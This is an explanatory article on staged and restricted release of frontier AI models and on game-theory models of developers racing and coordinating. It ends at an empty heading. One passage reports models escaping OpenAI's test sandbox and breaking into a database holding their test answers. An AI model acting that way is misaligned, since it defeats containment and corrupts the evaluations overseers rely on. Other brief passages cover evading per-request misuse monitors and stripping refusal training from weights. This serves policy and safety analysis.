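# Staged and Restricted Release of Frontier AI Models: Racing and Coordination Between Developers and Countries

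## What it means to release a model in stages or to a chosen few

Staged release and restricted access limit who can use a new artificial intelligence (AI) model and how soon. Developers apply them chiefly to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. During 2026 some developers gave their strongest models to a small group of approved users first, or delayed the downloadable version. The usual reason was computer security, because a model that finds software flaws for the owner to repair will also find them for an intruder. Waiting puts a developer at a disadvantage, since rivals may release in the meantime, and a government that orders a wait in one country changes what developers elsewhere stand to gain. People use the word "release" for arrangements that leave the developer with very different amounts of control.

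### Weights and release channels

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or *weights*. Anyone with a copy of them and the necessary hardware can run the model or train it further, which changes how it behaves. Large models need a lot of hardware. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* describes a French model with about a trillion parameters, and its maker, Mistral AI, gives only examples that run on eight graphics processors. Most hobbyists don't have access to such hardware, but a company, a university or a criminal group with money to rent machines probably does.

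A release channel is the way people get access to a model: inside the company, through a vetted programme, through a hosted service, or as a download. The channels differ in what the developer can do when somebody misuses the model. It may be able to monitor use, filter out certain requests or answers, or revoke the user's access.

With a hosted service, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. Users send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface) and get back only the model's answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Shevlane with the name "structured access" for this arrangement, which lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, adds rate limits, which slow down abuse at scale. The developer can also withdraw a whole model with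 little more than a notice. For example, an entry dated 29 September in Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) retires a document-reading model on the 30th.

Monitoring can miss misuse that is spread across several requests. Some business customers use OpenAI's models under Zero Data Retention terms, which means OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. Its existing safeguards judge each request on its own, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026). An attacker who splits one job into many innocent-looking requests would have a fair chance of getting past them. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across related requests.

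A vetted programme usually gives hosted access to applicants who pass a check. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, as TechInformed describes it, has several tiers and gives vetted users more capable and more permissive models for defensive security work. The developer knows more about these users and filters their requests less, because somebody who tests a hospital's network for weaknesses needs answers that a stranger shouldn't get. The vetting can fail. Solaiman mentions shared screens and shared credentials, and Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor of its developer, Anthropic, which had confined the model to about 50 partners. As long as the weights have not been copied elsewhere, the developer can end such unauthorised access once it knows of it.

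A developer that publishes a model's weights, making it an *open-weight* model, gives up this control. It cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines, and nobody can recall the copies. The developer can train the model beforehand to refuse certain requests, but Solaiman notes that users of a downloaded model can more easily erode or disable such controls. The developer can still restrict use through a licence, which works on firms it can sue. Mistral AI, for example, lets anyone train Mistral Large 4 further and use it commercially, but a firm that wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate agreement. A developer can also give the weights only to approved applicants. Solaiman calls this unreliable as a technical mechanism, because researchers pass files around within their circles, but she counts it as a guardrail because it makes sharing the model harder.

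| Release channel | Monitor | Filter | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Yes | Yes, though test versions often lack filters | Yes |
| Vetted programme, hosted | Yes, with known users | Yes, often looser on purpose | Yes, user by user |
| Public hosted service | Yes, with gaps where the developer keeps no data | Yes | Yes, by account or for everyone |
| Download | No | Only by training before publication, which users can undo | No |

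The large drop in control comes between the last two rows. A developer can move a model from a public service back into a vetted programme at any time, but it can't restrict a model again once people have downloaded it. Revoking access to a service doesn't undo earlier use, either. A customer who loses access still knows about any software flaws the model has found, and rivals may already have trained their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation.

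### Four arrangements that people confuse

In a *staged release*, the developer gives more people access to a model, or gives users more functions, in planned steps. *Restricted access* means that only users approved by the developer or a government can use the model. *Withholding* means choosing not to release a model, or not to release it through a particular channel such as a download. *Internal use without release* means that only the developer's staff can use the model.

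A staged release widens access over time, while a restricted release limits who has access, so a model can easily be under both. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and said it expected broader availability within weeks. That was restricted access as the first step of a staged release. Mythos Preview was only restricted, since Anthropic said it had no plan to make that model generally available. An outsider could not have told the two kinds of release apart from the list of users on launch day, because the difference lies in the next step the developer announces. Such announcements are easy to make, so "staged" is most informative when the developer has also said what must happen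 before the next step.

A developer can also withhold a model temporarily. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised, as the company's head of safety systems put it (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, still gave Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time.

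The older literature classifies releases somewhat differently. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between "open" and "closed" a false dichotomy and follows Solaiman's scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open (the last includes the training data and source code). The scale is useful, but staged release does not fit it well, because a developer can stage either a hosted service or a download. GPT-2, Solaiman's own example, might count as downloadable today, but she classifies it as staged because it was first released that way.

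GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is the precedent for most of this. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and published a much smaller version instead. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI turned this into a "staged release" only in May. It published a model of 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the nine months gave OpenAI time to analyse the risks of one size before publishing the next, while four outside research organisations studied the model. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt, an accusation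 that KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discusses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, left open whether withholding was right but objected to hints of danger without evidence, while The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision. Other groups could build the model anyway, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated it. At the last stage OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which could mean either that the caution had worked or that it had been unnecessary. OpenAI now stages its releases by customer group and set of functions and keeps the weights of its flagship models to itself throughout, and the main worry is now hacking rather than fake news.

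### Hard cases

Consider a model that anyone can buy but whose cyber functions are switched off for the general public. GPT-6 Astra comes close. On 1 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, its label for a model that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating brought a demand for stronger safeguards. Some cybersecurity customers got the model two days later, other paying customers were to follow, and users on the free tier and the cheapest plan got nothing, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. (A price is not restricted access in the sense used here, since anyone who pays gets in.)

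When a model has some abilities switched off for most users, the terms are more useful applied to each function than to the whole model. The general abilities go through a staged release, and the dangerous ones are under restricted access if only vetted users get them. This split depends on the developer hosting the model. The switched-off abilities are still in the weights, blocked by training or a filter, so a user who gets round these safeguards has the full model. A developer who published the weights could not keep the split up for long.

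Mistral Large 4 is a hard case for a different reason. Mistral AI opened it on 6 October 2026 as a public preview on its own service, with a note that open weights were coming soon, and put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 29 October. According to Mistral AI's launch announcement, Mistral Large 3 had been on Hugging Face from the start. The two-step release of Mistral Large 4 meets the definition of a staged release, because the wider step was planned and public. It is less clear whether staging the release improved safety. For 23 days Mistral AI could in principle have watched how people misused the model and cancelled the release of the weights, and it conceded, according to news.at, that the model might make real attacks easier. But it had publicly promised the weights by the end of the month, which left it little room to change course. By the company's own measurement,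 the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, but that figure describes the model as published, before anyone has retrained it. Chosen partners such as Orange Cyberdefense get a specialised variant, so the same product name covers both open weights and restricted access.

Weights can also be stolen or leaked during a hosted preview, before their planned release. In 2022, Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion first and make it downloadable later, but Solaiman reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

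A model that thousands of employees use every day but nobody outside the company can buy is in internal use and has not been released, even though it has far more users than GPT-5.6 Sol had in the first step of its release. The definitions depend on whether outsiders can reach a model, not on how much harm it could do. Internal use can still cause considerable harm. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how, in July 2026, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a stronger unreleased model got out of OpenAI's isolated test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the answers to their test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a plane on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers. OpenAI now separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, requires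 a safety review before a model moves from one to the next, and monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools.

Internal use also matters for competition. Anthropic said in June that its model Claude writes over 80 per cent of the company's internal code. A developer that releases nothing may therefore still be getting faster, and its rivals can't easily tell.

### Who decides what

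Developers choose a model's release channel, date and filters. The main developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Europe has Mistral AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are among the best known in China, and Mistral AI itself reports that Chinese open-weight models score above its Mistral Large 4 on a widely cited index. A developer that publishes a model's weights makes its release decision once. Other companies can then host, retrain or drop the model, within the terms of its licence. This means people can use a model without being customers of its developer. For example, Mistral AI sells access to Z.ai's GLM 5.3.

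Governments can ask for a delay, set conditions for sale on their territory, or forbid exports. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework in which the US government may examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. Participation is voluntary on paper, but the government approved access to GPT-5.6 "on a customer by customer basis", according to a company memo cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken Claude Fable 5 offline to comply with a directive against its use by foreign nationals. The European Union's AI Act has imposed general duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with some relief for freely licensed models unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a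 security assessment and a filing for services offered to the public that could sway opinion. None of these governments can retrieve weights already published abroad.

Two public bodies test frontier models, often before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, examines models under agreements with their developers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, does similar work, and independently judged Mythos Preview a "step up" in cyber capability over other frontier models. Both can report what they find, but neither licenses models, so the decision to release stays with the company or with a part of government that has the power to give orders. Private testers are in much the same position, though some now work inside the companies. In November 2026, OpenAI began giving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR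 and Transluce a secure place on its premises, under agreed rules for settling disputes and publishing results (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

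## Why competing developers release sooner than they would jointly choose

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a model. Each must decide whether to release it now or test it for two more months, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first. They represent everything a developer cares about, including sales, reputation and any harm it suffers from its own model.

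| | B tests for two more months | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for two more months | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases now | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by releasing. Releasing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both release and get 2, although both would prefer to have tested and got 3. Neither can do better by changing only its own decision, which makes this outcome a *Nash equilibrium*. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes a version in which two companies must each delay or rush a system that will manage power grids.

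A promise by A to test doesn't help, because if B believes it, B can release and get a payoff of 4. A rule that binds both developers helps because it leaves only two outcomes, that both test or that both release, and both prefer the first. The developers are in a release race because they release earlier than they would under such a rule.

The payoffs could arise if an early release wins customers worth 1.5 from the rival, and skipping the last two months of testing causes damage worth 1. The two developers share the damage equally, perhaps because a scandal hurts the whole industry. A developer that releases early therefore gains 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and its rival loses 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The 0.5 of damage that lands on the rival is a *hazard externality*, a danger that one developer's haste creates for others and that the developer ignores when deciding. If the developer had to bear all the damage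 itself, it would still gain 0.5 by releasing early. If customers stayed where they were, it would lose 0.5 and would choose to wait. With these numbers, developers release early mainly because they compete for customers.

Writers disagree about whether real developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every rival paused too, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Their statements are consistent with the payoffs in the table, but they would be equally consistent with a second case, in which releasing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4. In that case, a developer would want to test if it trusted its rival to test too, so the difficulty would be establishing trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that countries competing to build superintelligence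 are in the second case, and *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also rejects the comparison.

### An early model of safety against speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of the problem, lets teams choose any degree of caution, whereas the table allows only two choices. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

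If *n* teams all choose the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*, so they might as well all choose total safety. But take a team that doesn't know how capable anyone is, itself included, and that trims its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. In return it adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Trimming stops paying when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

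*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at total safety if that number is above 1. With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the teams mind each other's success only half as much, the danger disappears with two teams and falls to 60 per cent with five. It also falls when μ is large, which means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

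This race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent once each team knows its own capability, and stays at 67 per cent if the teams also know each other's. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has little room for caution. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

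### The forces in Gan's model

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't use calendar time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper from November, assigns months and probabilities to a similar race. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts with a model able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses how fast to develop AI during this period, but the model doesn't include release dates.

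A developer sets its speed by choosing its *research share*, the part of its computing power that it uses to make stronger models. Gan fixes safety research at 5 per cent and leaves the rest for customers. At a research share of 50 per cent, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving the share to 25 per cent extends the period only to about 22 months, because extra research computing has diminishing returns and because the supply of computing power doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more of it when it reaches the difficult later stages.

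The danger in the model is a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. It grows with capability and shrinks as safety research accumulates. With a delay, developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer exposed to the danger at that level. Gan calls the net effect the *value of a month*, the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. Cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the monthly risks, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. If a month is worth 8.3 per cent, a month's delay by all the developers lowers *H* by 0.083, which reduces the probability from 75 to about 73 per cent.

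The developers also compete for a commercial prize, which makes up half of the value at stake. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a given rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A developer that is a year ahead of two rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three were level. If everyone arrives a month later, nobody's chances change, because only the differences between arrival dates matter.

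The hazard externality arises because a catastrophe destroys all three businesses, whichever developer causes it. Each developer's work contributes a third of the total danger, so if one developer waits a month, the danger to all three falls by a third as much as it would if they all waited. That developer counts the benefit to itself but ignores the equal benefit to each of the other two.

These pieces are enough to work out when a developer stops slowing down. One more month of delay costs it 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and another 2.5 per cent because its odds of winning the prize get worse. It receives a third of the value of the month in return. So it accepts the delay only if the month is worth more than three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3. In symbols the threshold is

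*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the contest to a head start, and π the prize's share of the total value. Discounting contributes 0.25 to the 8.3, the hazard externality 0.50 and the contest about 7.5. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for everyone, the developers' odds of winning stay the same and they take the whole danger into account. They then accept any month worth more than 0.25 per cent.

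Gan got the 7.5 per cent for the contest by subtraction. Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, and calculated that a month is worth 8.3 per cent at that speed. Discounting and the externality account for only 0.75 percentage points of this, so Gan set the strength of the contest to make up the rest. The result shows how much a desire to win would have to matter if developers raced at that speed, but does not measure how much it actually matters.

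### What the race costs the developers

| Arrangement, with 5 per cent of computing for safety | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

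A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a complete stop, yet developers still reach the end in under six years, mostly because the supply of computing power keeps growing. The last row seems more useful for thinking about an actual agreement. A year's delay removes 28 percentage points of risk and the full common rule removes 69, so most of the benefit requires a delay of years.

Devoting more computing power to safety helps less if developers keep racing. In Gan's model, when every developer must put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety, developers respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, which leaves nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6 per cent, but it would be 4.1 per cent with the same safety share and a common rule on research. One of the proposals in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would prevent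 this response by combining a 25 per cent minimum for safety with a 70 per cent minimum for serving outside customers.

The contest's share of the risk depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first. Removing the contest and keeping the externality closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 per cent, and the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The two forces multiply each other because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger needs only a third as much reward to make speed worthwhile. Neither force alone therefore brings the developers anywhere near a research share of 50 per cent.

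### Acting alone, and adding rivals

If one of the three developers adopts the common rule's research share and the other two are free to respond, those two cut their own shares from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the fall comes from the first developer's own restraint, which almost removes one of three sources of danger. By Gan's formulas, this would lower the risk to about 61 per cent even if the rivals didn't react. Milder restraint has a similar proportional effect, since a developer that cuts its research share to 10 per cent gets 30 per cent of the benefit of a common rule at that share.

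How rivals respond to a developer's restraint also depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's baseline, the prize is just large enough, relative to the rest of the business, that a small act of restraint leaves rivals' speed unchanged. If it were smaller, they would speed up. A voluntary pledge by all three developers to keep to the common speed would not last, since each would gain by breaking it. Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026 either, because that voluntary agreement covers only safety controls and developers still have as much to gain from speeding up.

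In Gan's model, more competitors make each developer race harder. Two developers choose a research share of 11 per cent and run a 53 per cent risk, while four or five choose 95 per cent, the highest share the model allows, and run an 81 per cent risk. Gan assumes that when all developers move at the same speed, the total danger doesn't depend on how many there are, so the whole increase in risk comes from their incentives. If each new developer also adds its own danger, research shares can fall as the number of developers grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

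*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and splitting it among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off. Gan's results for four or five developers are hard to take literally, because a research share of 95 per cent leaves no computing power for customers, and real developers would not give up that income. This can happen in Gan's model because the developers' payoffs exclude what customers pay during the race.

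### If developers shared every finding

Gan's model has another way to end the race besides a common rule, which is for every developer to publish its capability findings at once. All of them then work from the same knowledge, so nobody can get ahead. Sharing also removes the externality. A developer with private findings gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival while adding only a third of the danger. When findings are shared, its effort brings the common arrival date forward by only a third as much, so the benefit shrinks in the same proportion as the danger. Each developer then weighs the two as the whole industry would, and total research effort falls to the same level as under the common rule.

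This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made the race worse. But the teams in their model learn how strong the others are without becoming any stronger themselves. A team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry, but it gains nothing by hurrying if the rival immediately gets everything it discovers.

Real open releases fall far short of Gan's ideal, most obviously because they come late. Mistral AI sold access to Mistral Large 4 for 23 days before it published the weights, and had the finished model to itself before that. Such a delay gives the publisher a head start and restores part of the contest. Developers also keep some of their research private, and a published model doesn't necessarily reveal the methods that produced it. Findings published in one country also reach rivals abroad, a complication Gan leaves out.

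This result is also limited as an argument for open weights because the catastrophe in Gan's model is developers losing control of their own AI. The model does not include criminals who download an AI's weights and remove its safeguards, which is the main danger that restricted releases are supposed to prevent. Complete openness could therefore ease the race between developers and still make misuse worse.

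### How far the numbers hold

The 75 per cent, the 18 months and the three developers are all inputs to the model. They come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe. Gan likewise says that the calculations describe a scenario and don't estimate any real developer's risk.

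Gan also tried a racing risk of 25 per cent. A common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8 per cent, so the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. A month of delay at racing speed is worth 1.7 per cent instead of 8.3. The contest's share of the gap, averaged over the two orders of removal, falls from 65 to 44 per cent. So the conclusion that the prize is the main cause of the race depends on believing that the danger is very high.

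Gan can't fit the model to a risk below about 11.8 per cent. At 10 per cent, a month is worth only 0.63 per cent at the assumed speed. That is less than the 0.75 per cent that discounting and the externality contribute, so the developers would go faster than 50 per cent even without a prize to compete for. This limit matters because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan replies that the model's figure assumes a full-speed takeoff and should therefore be higher than an ordinary forecast. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how much higher. Developers still race when the risk is low, but the prize isn't needed to explain it.

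The fit also fails if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month of waiting exposes developers to more of it and they have more reason to hurry. When Gan keeps the strength of the contest at its original value, developers facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put 95 per cent of their computing power into research. Takeoffs this short are plausible, since the median forecasts Gan quotes range from 9 to 18 months.

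These results also depend on safety research making progress while developers wait. If it made none, a month's delay would have negative value at every speed, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. In Gan's model, developers also choose one research share and keep it for the whole period. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead lets two firms choose how fast to advance, and in that model a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

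### From development speed to release dates

A developer can train its next model while holding back a finished one, so releasing later need not slow development. Gan's figures of 69 months and 5.8 per cent therefore can't be used to estimate what delaying releases would achieve. The reasoning about incentives is easier to apply to releases.

The contest in Gan's model carries over to AI if customers tend to stay with whoever serves them first. Only the gap between release dates then matters, so delaying every developer equally doesn't change anyone's place in the market. The hazard externality also carries over and is probably larger, because when criminals misuse a released model to break into a hospital's computers, most of the damage falls on people who don't develop AI. Gan's common rule serves the developers' joint interest and leaves out outsiders' losses and users' benefits. A release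 date that all the developers agreed on could therefore still be too early for the public, or too late for customers who would have gained from the model.

Delaying a release gives a developer time to test the AI model and improve its filters, and it can give defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the head start, in which a developer gives its new AI model to people who repair software while attackers have only the previous generation. Giving both sides the new AI model at once helps attackers more, because a defender must write, test and distribute a repair, while an attacker needs only one working exploit. For Claude Mythos Preview, the paper's model gives a best head start of 24 weeks, with attacks about a fifth less frequent than after an immediate public release.

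Those 24 weeks depend on a cost of delay that Landolt and colleagues chose themselves, because no public data exist for it. They took the AI model's abilities from estimates by a panel of experts simulated by a language model. They left competition between developers to future work. In their calculation, the best head start gets shorter as the cost of delay rises, and a rival about to release is an obvious reason for that cost to rise. Competition would then produce the same haste as in the two-developer game.

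In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models rivals choosing when to deploy a very powerful AI. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, but if the AI goes wrong, everyone is ruined. Because the ruin is equally bad for a player who waited, it cancels out when players compare deploying with waiting. Tan concludes that players will deploy even when they expect to lose by it, and that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter them. According to Tan, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find instead, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, that a large enough danger can make mutual caution stable. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because players in their model choose before the race begins, while in Tan's model the rival is already racing.

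The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of ruin. That assumption fails in the two-developer game because each early release adds its own damage. Among real developers, whether it holds probably depends on how far apart they are. A developer six months ahead of everyone else reduces the danger by testing for two more months, but the same delay reduces it much less if a rival will release an equally capable model next week.

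## When rivals hold back without being forced to

In the release game between developers A and B, a developer's payoff was 4 if it released alone and 3 if the two tested together. Suppose a developer that releases alone also takes all the blame when its model does harm, which lowers its payoff to 2.5, and everything else stays the same.

| | B tests for two more months | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
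| A tests for two more months | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A releases now | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by matching B's choice, getting 3 rather than 2.5 if both test and 2 rather than 1 if both release. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both test and one in which both release. Both developers prefer the first, and as long as each expects the other to test, neither needs a rule to make it wait. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma.

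Testing is the better choice for A only if it thinks the probability that B will test is above two thirds. Let *p* be that probability. Testing is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and releasing 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so testing is worth more when *p* is above two thirds. A developer that is only 60 per cent sure that its rival will test will release, although it would have preferred that both test. In the original game, releasing was worth 1 more than testing at every value of *p*, so no amount of trust would have led A to test.

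### What makes a rival easier to trust

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use this comparison to find what makes companies likelier to cooperate on safety. Companies are likelier to cooperate when they trust each other more, gain more by cooperating, lose less if they turn out to be cooperating alone, gain less by cheating, and do worse if everyone cheats. In the example, shifting any one of these payoffs by half a point in favor of cooperation lowers the trust A needs from two thirds to one half. The effect is the same whether the developer that waited wins back some customers or the developer that didn't loses slightly more to bad press.

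If A shows that it expects B to wait, B has more reason to expect A to wait. Suspicion spreads in the same way, so Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness, without which one misread signal could make each side trust the other less and less. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little experimental support for this. It found that a player's position in the race and its opponent's behaviour both influenced unsafe choices, but these were exploratory findings from a short, stylised race in which players risked only their own losses.

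Companies can build trust by explaining their release decisions and letting outsiders look at their work. Askell and colleagues suggest doing this in small steps, so that no one gains much by cheating on any one step. It also helps if companies know they share a worry. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. But the signatures don't bind the employers, and the statement describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

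The most encouraging precedent is only partly voluntary. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. People generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. Askell and colleagues think this may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties.

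They also point out how much their analysis simplifies. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, or cut corners without intending to, and it may not be clear whether a rival has kept its word. That uncertainty matters a lot for releases, because a developer that says it is still testing one model may be training its successor at full speed. On the other hand, a single-round game leaves out the fact that real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so a developer that cheats can expect its rivals to respond.

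### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models two firms that keep responding to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed), which it can change at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g*, slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. This risk remains even if the firm pauses, until the threshold catches up.

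A firm that improves its capability at full speed raises its own profit at a yearly rate α and lowers its rival's at a yearly rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

Under *racing*, both firms always go at full speed. Under *pacing*, two firms that are level on the threshold advance at speed *g* and stay on it. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may keep advancing for a while, but then it pauses or slows down until its rival is level.

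In an example with invented numbers, *g* = 0.6 and the hazard, the yearly risk of disaster above the threshold, is a constant *h*. Two firms start at the threshold, each earning 1 a year, with α = 0.25 and β = 0.15. If both race, their profits grow by α − β, or 10 per cent a year. If both pace, their profits grow at 0.6 times that rate, or 6 per cent a year.

A profit of 1 a year that grows at rate *x* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*) today, where *r* is the discount rate. A constant risk of losing everything works like a higher discount rate. So the two options are worth

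pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1 / (*r* + *h* − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which means when

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

Pacing lowers the firms' growth by 4 percentage points a year, and they accept that loss if pacing removes a risk of at least 4 per cent a year, whatever the discount rate.

A firm whose rival never slows down needs a stronger reason to slow down itself. The rival's progress cuts the firm's profit growth by 15 points a year whether or not the firm slows down. If the firm is ahead and slows from full speed to 0.6, it gives up another 0.4 × 25 = 10 points. It therefore slows down only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, or 10 per cent a year, and even then it avoids the danger only until the rival catches up.

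| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 4% a year | Racing. Permanent pacing from a level start is impossible |
| 4% to 10% a year | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing. Always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Between 4 and 10 per cent, the firms are again playing an assurance game. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. They can sustain it if each threatens to race forever once the other fails to pace. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down, and its rival catches up and races on. This misplaced trust leaves the firm's profits worth only about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start.

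Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because the firms have less growth to give up. With *g* at 0.8, the figures of 4 and 10 per cent in the table fall to 2 and 5 per cent.

### What the theorems don't promise

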